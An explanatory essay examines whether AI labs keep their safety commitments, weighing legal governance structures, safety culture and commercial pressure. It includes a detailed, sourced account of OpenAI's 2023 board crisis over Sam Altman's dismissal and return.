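# Governance structures and safety culture as explanations of whether AI labs keep their commitments

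## What AI labs have promised, and two explanations of why promises last

Several AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, have publicly promised to put safety or the common good ahead of profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI researchers and has written a similar purpose into its founding documents. Both companies have raised billions of dollars from investors who expect a return.

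A safety commitment is an AI lab's public promise to do or refrain from something for safety or public benefit, even to its own disadvantage. It persists if its substance, not just its wording, survives once keeping it puts the lab at a disadvantage or the people who made it leave. Some commitments have persisted so far, and labs have weakened or dropped others.

One explanation of why AI labs keep or break their promises is governance structure, meaning legally defined powers over a company, such as the power to appoint directors, veto decisions or sue. The second is safety culture, the shared norms and habits by which staff and managers treat safety, together with leadership belief, meaning what a lab's leaders believe about AI's risks and their own duties. Commercial pressure, the push from investors, computing costs and rivals to act like an ordinary profit-seeking company, is a third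 possible explanation, and it may account for a good deal that the first two do not.

### What the labs have promised

Mission statements are the broadest commitments and the easiest to edit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut its statement from several sentences to one that doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring.

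Other commitments limit profit. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, it capped investors' returns at up to 100 times what they put in. It said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did this because uncapped returns might tempt it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

A third group of commitments covers when to halt. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Labs also promise resources for safety work. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* that the company would make "significant use" of the resources of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls its for-profit company, to address new risks. He gave no figure. Some commitments rule out certain uses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the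 US government unrestricted military access to its models. The government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk and ordering federal users to stop using Claude, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026).

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what labs do about extreme risks, asks labs to distinguish their plans for various situations from binding promises. It also recommends conditional commitments, which take effect only if certain warning signs appear, or only if every other leading lab agrees to do the same. The labs' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are also conditional, since they are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A conditional promise can go years without being kept or broken if its condition isn't met.

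It can be hard to tell whether a commitment is still in force. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 omit the 2018 Charter's promise to stop and assist a rival. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, and he pledges openness about when and why the principles change. Desmarais read this as the end of the 2018 promise, yet OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026. Only if a rival came close to AGI would it become clear whether OpenAI still meant to keep the promise.

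### The legal forms behind the promises

Anthropic explains in its account of its governance that only the stockholders of an ordinary company can elect, remove or sue its directors, and that directors often take part of their pay in shares. Both facts push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. The labs have tried several ways to reduce this pressure.

Nonprofit control puts a charity in charge of a company. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors' duty is to serve its purpose. A management scholar writing for Digital Planet lists their duties as obedience to the mission, care in making decisions, and loyalty, which means avoiding conflicts of interest. A nonprofit may own a profit-making business, as the Lenfest Institute owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, and OpenAI's nonprofit has the same position above the company that takes investors' money. The weak point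 of this structure is enforcement of the mission. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, donors cannot sue if the nonprofit violates its mission. That right belongs to the directors themselves and the state attorney general, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that also commits to a public benefit named in its founding document. The Delaware Code requires its directors to balance that benefit with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But under the same statute, directors owe no duty to the people who would enjoy the benefit. Stockholders who hold enough stock can sue over how directors strike this balance, though courts defer heavily to directors who acted with care and without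 conflicts. The form therefore permits directors to favour the mission but does very little to make them do so. Anthropic, a Delaware PBC, makes much the same point and gives it as its reason for adding a trust.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning it has a stated purpose but no beneficiaries who could take a bad trustee to court, so somebody else must hold the right to enforce it. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special class of stock that carries the right to elect a majority of the board. The company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious, since stockholders have little reason to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable. Anthropic also included a stockholder override, which lets a large majority of stockholders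 change or end the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

The word "charter" has two meanings here. A corporate charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the legal document that creates a company and sets, among other things, which class of stock elects which directors. Anthropic put its trust's voting rights in its corporate charter. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of principles that names nobody with a right to enforce it.

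Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for the people whom OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements put in charge. These are directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

### Who decides what the promise left open

The structural explanation is based on the economics of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman began developing in 1983. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long-term contract for pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash, which the contract does not cover. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine's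 owner can supply it or demand a high price for supplying low-ash coal instead, and the plant has no other supplier.

When a contract leaves something out, the outcome depends on who holds the right to decide it. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart separate the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that cover everything else, and define ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. If the power plant buys the mine, the plant's owner can order low-ash coal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote more generally in *Contract Theory* (2016) that a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do must instead specify who decides when they disagree.

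Safety commitments are very incomplete promises. OpenAI's clause on assisting a rival, for example, doesn't specify which projects count as value-aligned or exactly how close to success a rival must be. The Charter gives a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the rest to "case-by-case agreements". Someone would have to decide when the clause applied, and on the structural explanation, its effect depends on how that person is free and inclined to interpret it.

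Ownership also shapes what people do before any dispute arises. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) treat ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. In one of their examples, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to one rich customer. No long-term contract is possible, so everyone bargains over the gain afterwards. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must strike a deal with both skipper and customer. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the cost, so he does not learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced and has no part in the bargaining, so the chef expects half, or 120, and goes ahead. The chef's tastes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from ownership. Applied to a lab, the argument is that staff will lean toward the interests of whoever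 can shut them out of its computers and models.

Two things limit how far this supports the structural explanation. Hart himself points out that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because she could still demand high pay as an employee. Much of a lab's value lies in researchers who can leave together and take its abilities with them, which gives them leverage known as the exit threat.

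Formal power is also limited by what its holders know. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal (such as a board) learns enough to judge a decision with probability *E*, and her subordinate (the management) does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks what she prefers, but an uninformed one does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests are not too far apart. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, with invented figures, if a board understands one decision in five and its managers understand nine in ten, the managers are in control 72% of the time, though the board has given up no legal power. Aghion and Tirole show that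 overload and urgency both increase the subordinate's real authority. Mission guardians at a fast-moving lab plausibly face both, particularly if they have demanding jobs elsewhere. Anthropic's first five trustees all ran or had founded other organisations.

The theory also has a gap, at least for this purpose, because it identifies who decides but doesn't explain whether mission guardians will want to decide for the mission. The usual worry is that pressure from founders, investors and staff will make them do too little. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and damage both the investors and the mission.

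### Culture where the contract is silent

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary of the review meeting on the Chernobyl accident. People in the nuclear industry began using it before anyone had defined it. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive as an overriding priority "the attention warranted by their significance". Good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. Safety has to override production and project schedules when they conflict with it, and staff need a questioning attitude that management welcomes.

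The group foresaw that everyone who read its description would reply "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for tangible signs, such as whether safety work gets adequate resources and whether an internal unit scrutinises practice and reports to senior management. Anyone assessing an AI lab's culture from outside can expect the same reply.

The IAEA group treated structure as part of safety culture, which it described as "attitudinal as well as structural". It placed national legislation at the top, with regulators below it. AI labs have had far less legislation and regulation above them. One reason Anthropic gave for creating its trust was that laws and social norms had yet to catch up with AI. Defining safety culture more narrowly, as only shared norms and habits, makes it possible to compare culture with legal powers as explanations of whether labs keep their commitments,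 but it leaves out part of what the IAEA group meant.

The economist David Kreps offered an explanation of why norms might hold even when they cost money. Like Hart, he started from the fact that contracts cannot cover everything. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, wrote that economists lacked "a framework for dealing with the unforeseen". As Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective*, gaps in an employment contract leave one side, usually the employer, to decide as events arise. Workers accept this if they trust the employer to be fair, and the employer has a reason to be fair while a good reputation is worth keeping. But when something happens that nobody foresaw, it is hard to tell whether the employer acted fairly. For Kreps, corporate culture is the set of principles that lets people judge. From these principles, staff know what to expect in cases no rule covers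 and can see when managers have departed from them.

In this account, the reputation belongs to the firm, so a series of leaders can inherit it and have an interest in passing it on intact, even if each serves only briefly. This distinguishes culture from a leader's own beliefs, which the firm loses when that leader leaves.

In Kreps's account, the principle lasts because a reputation for keeping it is valuable, which is a more self-interested mechanism than talk of culture usually suggests. If breaking a safety commitment became worth more to a lab than that reputation, his argument would give no reason to expect the lab to keep it. Some staff would still hold to the commitment out of conviction, and the cultural explanation depends on there being a fair number of them.

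### The pull of the market

Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales also supplied the best-known account of how commercial pressure weakens a company's good intentions. They call it amoral drift, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies it to the labs. A bidder might offer to buy a public company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by polluting. Many stockholders would rather it stayed clean, but each holds too few shares to affect the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors expect this, so they make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs. Even without a bidder, directors tend to believe that the law obliges them to maximise stockholder value.

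In July 2026, a Delaware court weakened that last link. Under the *Revlon* standard, judges ask whether directors selling control of a company sought the best price. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the standard cannot apply to a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must by statute weigh other interests too. PBC directors can no longer argue that the law made them take the highest bid, though they may still take it.

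Hart and Zingales's remedies move power away from stockholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that the two labs guarded against the wrong people. At a private lab, the strongest pressure for profit may come from what the chapter calls superstakeholders: employees paid in equity, and suppliers such as Microsoft that have a large share in future profits. This complicates the cultural explanation, because the staff whose norms are supposed to make a lab keep its commitments are often also people who will be much richer if it grows quickly.

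### Where the explanations part

For much of a lab's life the three explanations lead one to expect the same behaviour. They come apart in three situations.

| | Governance structure | Safety culture and leadership belief | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders leave | The commitment survives if the same powers stay in the same kind of hands | It survives if the norms are shared; it fades if it rested on the leaders' own beliefs or if like-minded staff leave too | Little changes, since successors face the same investors and rivals |
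| Keeping the promise becomes expensive | It holds where someone with no stake in profit has the final say, and gives way where the company can rewrite it alone | It holds while staff would object and be heeded | It weakens, whatever the structure or culture, and soonest where rivals have made no such promise |
| Formal power and staff opinion collide | The holder of the legal power prevails | Staff prevail if they are united and hard to replace | The side that investors and suppliers back prevails |

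The last row should be the most informative, and it describes OpenAI's situation in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. But even a conflict between board and staff can be hard to interpret, because staff who defy a board may be defending their norms, their leader or their shares. A victory for staff would count against the simpler belief that legal powers are enough, but it would not refute Hart, because under his theory legal control is already worth little over people nobody can replace.

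Leadership departures are most useful for distinguishing the influence of a lab's culture from that of its leaders' beliefs, but only if the successor thinks differently.

### Promises nobody has had to pay for

If keeping a promise doesn't reduce profits, a lab whose trustees vigilantly guard its mission will keep it, and so will a lab full of worried engineers or one that cares only about money. An observer who sees the promise kept therefore learns almost nothing about which kind of lab it is. In a made-up example, suppose a purely profit-seeking lab would keep such a promise 95 times in 100, and a lab with vigilant trustees 99 times. Seeing the promise kept then favours the lab with vigilant trustees by only 99 to 95. If keeping the promise would greatly reduce profits, so that the profit-seeking lab keeps it 20 times in 100 and the lab with vigilant trustees 60, the same observation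 favours the lab with vigilant trustees by three to one.

OpenAI's profit cap was barely a constraint for most of its life. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion, a limit of 100 times would have applied only after $1.3 trillion in returns. That is more than the roughly $800 billion at which Desmarais valued the whole company in April 2026. Early backers who bought in cheaply might have reached their limit sooner. In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", in a letter quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. The years the cap lasted are therefore poor evidence that anything was keeping it in place. Its removal is more informative, and suggests that a limit can become a burden well before anyone reaches it, perhaps because new investors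 dislike it.

Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and that it built its Long-Term Benefit Trust for extreme events. If that is right, a long record of kept promises at Anthropic comes mostly from periods when nothing tested them.

Dropped commitments also need careful interpretation, because a lab may have learned that a precaution was unnecessary. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights (the trained parameters) of GPT-2, an early language model, and calls the worry misplaced in retrospect. Loosening a precaution after the danger has proved small is different from loosening it when a competitor pulls ahead, but a company may well describe both in the same words.

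Anthropic's refusal over military use is a better test than most, since the penalty was real and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28. The refusal counts against the idea that labs always give in to commercial pressure, though it also brought in some business when some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude. It does not show which of the other explanations is right, because trustees guarding the mission, a chief executive acting on his beliefs, and a staff unwilling to build for unrestricted military use would all have led to the same decision.

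## The power to dismiss a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The dismissal is the clearest case so far of people charged with protecting a lab's mission using a legal power against the wishes of its staff and investors.

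Most of the inside evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, brought against it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and jurors in Oakland heard them, in person or on video, in April and May 2026. Almost every witness had a personal interest. Altman was a defendant. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief in 2023, has since co-founded her own AI company. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, valued his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the independent directors, were defending a decision that had lost them their seats.

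### The board's powers on paper

In 2023, OpenAI was a group of companies controlled by a nonprofit. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of that business. Microsoft held a minority economic interest and had no board seat.

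Rights to OpenAI's profits were largely separate from voting power. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft would receive 49% of profits, and the nonprofit only 2% until outside investors had collected $261 billion. These figures come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

The nonprofit's board had six members at the start of November: three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora). A majority could add or remove directors, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

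Hardly anyone disputed that the board could dismiss its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told jurors that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's work. He said the board may dismiss a chief executive if it concludes that he is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

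Finding four votes out of six was harder. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the board's majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The remaining directors were meanwhile trying to recruit new ones. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a specialist in AI safety, and that his own candidates generally came from commercial start-ups. Adding one or two directors could have ended that majority, which may help explain why the board then acted so hastily.

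### From Thursday to Tuesday

The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

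Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the change on Friday. The board's stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Brockman was to step down as chair and keep his job, but he quit. McCauley testified that directors soon heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

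On Saturday, as far as Sutskever could remember, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the board about the proposal, but Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He recalled a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei, who help run Anthropic, expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and remembered the other directors as far more open to it, Toner most of all. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

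The possible merger with Anthropic is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would honour its Charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. A merger would have looked a little like keeping that promise, but Toner describes a board looking for a way out of a crisis, and Anthropic was not about to build AGI.

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would go against the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

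On Sunday the board wrote that its decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". It also replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Around 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and Murati answered "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi".

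Microsoft had meanwhile offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", and denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. On Monday, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter, Murati first, in which they threatened to take up Microsoft's offer unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned.

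Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because people kept signing the letter all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that the journalist Kara Swisher counted 505 out of 700 employees early on, and that Bloomberg had more than 700 out of about 770 by the afternoon. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) gives more than 730. The best figure for the end of Monday is 747 out of 770, or 97%, from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Field's "more than 750" refers to the days that followed. Swisher's 700 was probably a low estimate of the workforce, since the Associated Press (AP) was already using 770 on Monday. The AP could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

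Many of the people signing were also waiting to sell shares in the company. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to end in early December. The buyers had not yet wired the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

Sutskever signed the letter too and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary,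 also joined the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at that point.

After Sutskever changed sides, the three directors who held out still formed a majority of the four-member board. No investor or employee could legally remove them, so the reversal needed their consent. According to California Insider, Altman confirmed this at the trial, saying that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board. He had said on an earlier podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

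### Was a safety commitment at stake?

In December 2023, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

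Murati's testimony also supports this. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and created chaos, and she described her concerns as "completely management related".

McCauley's account is harder to square with this. In a passage that Heath quotes, a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision. Three concerned reviews by the joint safety board, which was supposed to examine models before release:

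- Altman said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.
- He did not disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review.
- He said that the legal department had told him a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need such a review.

McCauley regarded the first and last of these statements as misrepresentations. She also agreed that Altman's stalling over a director with expertise in AI safety had worsened the board's concerns. The other two incidents were his failure to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

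Despite her own description of her concerns, Murati supported part of this by testifying that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's evidence on the same matter was weak because he had relied on what Murati told him and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

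WilmerHale and the former directors may disagree less than they appear to. A board can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells it about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous. Toner told the court that no single incident led to the dismissal. CBS News quotes her describing a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. The directors had given a similar reason before the trial, in their statement on the Sunday of the crisis, when they wrote that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Schizer, answering hypothetical questions,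 said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority helps explain what the board was trying to protect. If the managers in the earlier invented example withhold enough information to halve the share of decisions the board understands, their effective control rises from 72% to 81% without any change to the bylaws. Dismissal is a blunt remedy for this, but it may be the only one a part-time board has.

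In dismissing Altman, the directors were trying to enforce a basic commitment, that a board loyal to the mission would govern the company. OpenAI's more specific promises, such as withholding a risky model, depended on that commitment. The dismissal did not test any of those promises, because the directors were not ordering Altman to halt anything.

The outside review calls for some caution because OpenAI published only a summary and the review was done for a board that owed its seats to the settlement. Shivon Zilis, a former director, complained at the trial that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever, who opposed Altman's return until he feared for the company, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review.

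### The arithmetic of holding firm

A small game, with invented numbers, can illustrate why directors with a legal majority gave way. Suppose the board values holding firm at 10 if the staff stay and at 1 if they leave. It values reversing at 4, because the company survives but the board's authority is badly damaged. If the staff leave with probability *p*, holding firm is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 10 − 9*p*.

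This falls below 4, the value of reversing, once *p* exceeds 2/3. A board that expects an even chance of a walkout should therefore hold firm, which is worth 5.5, but one that puts the chance at nine in ten should reverse, because holding firm is then worth only 1.9.

Without Microsoft's offer, anyone who resigned would have had to look for work alone, and many might have waited to see what happened. If *p* had been 0.3 as a result, holding firm would have been worth 7.3, and the directors could have outlasted the crisis. Because the offer was open to everyone, staff could threaten to leave as a group and keep working together. In this game, the directors only had to think it more than two-thirds likely that the staff meant it, so the threat could succeed even if many of them were bluffing.

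The offer also made a walkout worse for the mission. If OpenAI's researchers had scattered among many employers, the board would have lost its company, but nobody would have gained the whole team. At Microsoft, they would have built the same kind of systems together without a nonprofit overseeing them. The table shows how this and two other changes move the threshold.

| Situation | Value of holding firm if staff leave | Value of reversing | Board reverses once *p* exceeds |
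|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Staff would scatter, not move together | 3 | 4 | 6/7 |
| A third of staff would stay with the board | 4 | 4 | Never |
| The directors get better terms for reversing | 1 | 6 | 4/9 |

A divided workforce would have helped the board most. Suppose a share *k* of the staff would stay whatever happened, raising the value of what remained to 1 + 9*k*. Once *k* reaches 1/3, or 257 of the 770 employees, the board does at least as well by holding firm as by reversing, even if everyone else is certain to leave. By Monday night only 23 had not signed, and some of those may have been asleep or on holiday rather than willing to stay.

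The values the directors placed on the outcomes matter too. Toner's remark about destroying the company implies that she valued a walkout at well above 1. If all the directors had valued it at 4 or higher, no threat from staff could have moved them, and Murati's text about their not caring if everyone quit suggests that she believed they did. Yet they reversed the next day. They may have reconsidered what a walkout would mean, or the terms may have improved. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, D'Angelo remained on it, and an outside review followed. If such terms raised the value of reversing from 4 to 6, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 4/9.

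### Why nearly everyone signed

Staff framed their letter in terms of OpenAI's mission. They told the directors that the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company", and that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also objected to the replacement of Murati, in a passage that InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes. An employee who cared a great deal about safety could have signed in good faith, because the board had offered no evidence against Altman and the company had told staff in a weekend memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices.

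Sworn testimony best supports the explanation that people backed Altman's return because they feared OpenAI would collapse. Murati said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever, asked why he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal, answered "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the case against Altman, so they can hardly have signed the staff letter demanding his return out of confidence in him.

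Money mattered as well, though the evidence about ordinary staff is mostly anonymous. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider. One employee did not think Altman was the best chief executive but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". According to Best of AI's summary of the same interviews, Microsoft had verbally promised to match employees' pay, but they doubted that it would replace their shares.

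While Microsoft was considering hiring the staff, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in a text message that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The $25 billion averages about $32 million each for 770 people, though the real amounts surely varied widely. Sutskever said he was not concerned about losing his own equity.

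Loyalty to Altman and to colleagues is harder to separate from other motives. Hundreds of employees posted hearts in his support, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Wccftech, citing the Business Insider interviews, reported that some also felt pressure to sign. By the time 505 names were on the letter, anyone who refused would soon be in a small and visible minority under a chief executive who might well come back. The 242 signatures added between that count and Monday night are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the earlier ones.

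Any of these motives could have led people to sign, so the signatures don't show how common each was. They do show that the staff could act together, but that is different from having a strong safety culture, in which, as the IAEA's advisory group described it, people have a questioning attitude and management welcomes it. Murati gave Altman written criticisms in 2022, but a year later OpenAI's chief scientist was sending his by disappearing email. McCauley testified that the board had heard of a toxic culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. Toner said Murati would not tell her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would decide it.

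### A weak structure or a badly used one

On one reading, the board's legal powers failed because staff and investors were stronger. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft, as both investor and supplier, and to "an irreplaceable labor force". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that replacing a board for trying to do its core duty suggests that the nonprofit is the subordinate partner. In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson compare the staff's action to unionisation without a union and warn that it could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their boards.

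This is the situation Hart described when he noted that buying a mine is worth little if its manager is indispensable. The crisis cannot show, however, whether pressure from staff or from financial backers was decisive, because staff, investors and Microsoft all opposed the board. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing, sold access to its models and built products on them. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He told jurors he had been trying to reassure people who feared that everything would crumble. Zilis took the original remark to mean complete control.

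On the other reading, OpenAI's structure might have worked if its designers and directors had done better. MacLellan (2023) notes in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that the board was small, the chair did not take part in the decision, and the big investors learned of it when everyone else did. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale criticised the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner's testimony confirmed that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman or looked at their personnel files.

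Some of the evidence would not have withstood a challenge. In his memo Sutskever repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He also suggested in the memo that directors might talk to several other people, but he did not know whether they had. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

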